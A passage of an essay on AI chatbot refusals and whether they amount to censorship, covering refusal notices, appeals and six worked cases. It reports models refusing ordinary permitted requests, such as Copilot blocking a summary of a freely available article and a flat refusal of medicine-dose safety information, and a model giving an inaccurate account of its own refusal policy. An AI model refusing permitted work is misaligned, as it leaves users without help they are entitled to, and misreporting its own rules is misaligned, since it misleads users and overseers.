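- Parents should consent before a minor uses the model, and choose when it should notify them.
- Models should adapt their wording to the user, since a blunt refusal may alienate someone vulnerable.
- People researching sensitive material could verify their age or sign in from a non-personal account.
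- Models should offer a milder or partial answer where they can.
- When a model has to refuse, it should briefly explain why and suggest an alternative.

The last two proposals are the most useful, provided the model labels partial answers as partial. Letting users choose between replies could make refusals harder to notice, because the people in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred vague partial answers to open refusals. El Touny thinks an identity check would have been a better response than Copilot's refusal to summarise the Lavender article. It would have been some improvement, but nobody should have to identify themselves to get a summary of an article that was free to read. Notifying parents may protect some children, but it could also stop a teenager from asking about abuse at home.

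None of these proposals gives users a way to appeal. The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but reviewing every disputed refusal by hand would be impractical for a chatbot with a billion users. A developer could instead let users flag refusals, have outside reviewers examine a random sample, and publish what it changed as a result. The review would come too late for the user who flagged the refusal, but it could correct the rule for everyone else.

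### Objections to explaining every refusal

The work of explaining every refusal is a fair reason for a developer to give less detail in some notices, but not to leave out the notice altogether. Displaying a sentence takes almost no work, but the developer also has to record which safeguard stopped the answer. This is fairly easy for a classifier, which can attach a category to each block. It is much harder for a refusal that the model learned in training, because there may be no record of the cause.

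Another objection is that explanations can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, told the Oversight Board that its refusal to target world leaders "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", though it wrote flyers against Donald Trump. An explanation like this can be worse than none, because users who believe it will wrongly think the model treats all political figures alike, which gives them a reason not to complain.

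Products can solve this by taking the explanation from a better source than the model's own account. If a classifier blocks a request, the product can display the category the classifier recorded. If the refusal comes from training and nobody knows the cause, the product can display a notice that this model sometimes declines such requests and that the developer hasn't identified a rule requiring it to. Few companies would want to publish that notice, but it would be accurate, and users would learn from it that another model might answer.

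Developers also worry about helping malicious askers. If a notice included the exact phrase that triggered a block, an attacker could remove it and try again. A notice that gives only the subject avoids most of this risk. Someone who asks how to make a chemical weapon learns nothing useful from being told that the model won't explain it. Appeals need similar care, because a reviewer who explains precisely why a borderline request failed may show an attacker how to get the next one through.

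A government may also forbid a company to reveal the government's demands. The company can still publish its general policy and, where the law allows, the number of demands it received. If it can't publish even these, users should at least be able to learn that local law restricts the answers in their country.

### Six refusals

Suppose a user in Sydney asks Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer criticising Thailand's king, and the model declines. In the Board's tests, it usually declined such requests and cited Thai law, but it wrote every flyer against King Charles III, so it could have written this one. Thailand's laws protect the king from criticism, and a developer that refuses because of them is keeping an opinion from users. The barrier is small for someone who can switch to Grok but serious for an employee allowed to use only products built on Gemini 3 Pro. For that employee, the refusal is probably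 censorship, at least if Google has learned of the pattern and kept it. That judgment would change if the model wrote the flyer once the user explained that the protest was in Sydney, because the refusal would then look like a precaution against someone being arrested in Thailand.

Copilot's refusal to summarise the Lavender article doesn't count as censorship on the present evidence. Copilot could probably have written the summary, but a filter for violent material may have stopped it, and such a filter needn't favour any opinion about the war. The refusal also barely hindered El Touny, who easily got the summary elsewhere. It was still a bad refusal, because "blocked content" didn't make clear who had blocked the article or why. The verdict would change if both Copilot readily summarised equally violent articles about other armies and the user had no practical alternative. El Touny raises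 the problem of having no alternative, asking what would happen to someone whose country or organisation offered only Copilot.

Refusing to give synthesis steps for a nerve agent isn't censorship, because the refusal aims to prevent a concrete harm. It is also justified for a public chatbot, since the possible harm is enormous and the few people with a legitimate need for the steps usually work in institutions that can provide them. The verdict could change if the model refused more than this, because users should still be able to ask how these weapons affect the body, what to do after exposure, why countries banned them and whether a particular government has used them. If the model discussed accusations against one government but not similar accusations against another, the developer would need to explain why, and the refusal might well be censorship.

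A parent who asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous and gets a flat refusal has received a bad answer but hasn't been censored. The developer is trying to prevent an overdose, but a safe completion would do that while still helping the parent. In ChatGPT, the refusal would also conflict with OpenAI's commitment to "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". The refusal would be censorship if the developer were hiding a medicine's risks to keep users from thinking badly of an advertiser's product, and users couldn't easily learn about those risks elsewhere.

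Refusing advice on getting round an unjust rule may be the wrong decision, but it usually isn't censorship either, because the model withholds practical help rather than an opinion. The purpose of the rule can change that verdict. If a journalist wants to get a report past a government censor, and the model declines because the government forbids it, the developer is helping to enforce a restriction on what people may read. That is censorship if the journalist has no other good source of help. Mowshowitz notes that the new Spec's description of root rules puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of "applicable laws". Read literally, this could lead a model to refuse the journalist, so OpenAI should make clear that a law against criticism isn't enough reason to refuse.

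A shop's AI assistant that declines to discuss politics isn't censoring customers. It can probably answer, but the shop wants it to talk about shoes and deliveries, whatever a customer's opinions are, and customers can easily discuss politics elsewhere. OpenAI gives businesses wide freedom to set such limits, reasoning that businesses with overly restrictive ones will lose customers. A refusal could be censorship if a customer asked whether forced labour had produced the cotton in a shirt, because that political question is also about the product. If the assistant praised the shop's suppliers but refused to mention credible accusations against them, it would be protecting the shop from an unwelcome conclusion. That refusal would be censorship if customers couldn't easily find the accusations elsewhere.

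### How to check a verdict

In these cases, the subject of the request matters less than the reason for the refusal. Three of the six requests are openly political, but only refusing the flyer is probably censorship as described, and even that depends on the user's alternatives. A developer that refuses because of a law against criticism is carrying out that law's purpose, even if it has no opinion about the king or the journalist's report.

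The test for censorship also doesn't show whether a refusal was a good decision. The Copilot refusal and the flat answer to the parent both fail the user, though neither is censorship by that test. A developer that defended them by proving it hadn't censored anyone would have answered only part of the complaint.

Users can often investigate the reason by changing one detail of a request, such as the king, the army or the place of the protest. They need to repeat each version, because models answer partly at random. In the Board's tests, Gemini 3 Pro declined four of five flyers against Thailand's king and none of five against Britain's. Suppose that the choice of king made no difference and that four of the ten requests were going to fail anyway. There are 210 ways to choose which four fail, and in only five of them do all four fall on the Thai king. The probability is therefore

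5 / 210 ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. By contrast, if a user tries each king once and one request fails, there is an even chance that it will be the Thai king's. That result is no evidence of unequal treatment. Even the 2.4% overstates the evidence if someone has compared many leaders and reported only the most striking pair, so it helps to choose the comparison before running the test.

### Where reasonable people would still differ

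People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about the flyer. Messina's definition of censorship doesn't require a barrier, so someone who follows it could say that a refusal made because of Thailand's laws is censorship even if Grok writes the flyer a minute later. An attempt at censorship that fails today may succeed when the user has fewer alternatives, which is a good reason to object to it now.

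They may also disagree about a user who really is in Thailand. One person might want the model to warn about the law and then write the flyer, since an adult can decide whether to risk prison. Another might point out that the flyer could endanger friends who help hand it out, or that the company's local staff could face prosecution. The company might have to choose between offering Thais a restricted chatbot and offering them none. A restricted chatbot that openly says what it can't discuss would still help people with medicine, schoolwork and most other subjects. But accepting the restriction could make it easier for other governments to demand the same.

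The hardest disagreements are about unjust rules, because somebody has to decide which rules are unjust. Most people would help the journalist, but they would disagree about helping someone evade a tax, a vaccine requirement or a limit on protests near hospitals. A model that helped only when its developer disliked the rule would favour the developer's politics. If it helped everyone, it would also help people evade rules that protect others. A model can at least give people on either side the arguments for and against the rule and describe any legal way to challenge it.
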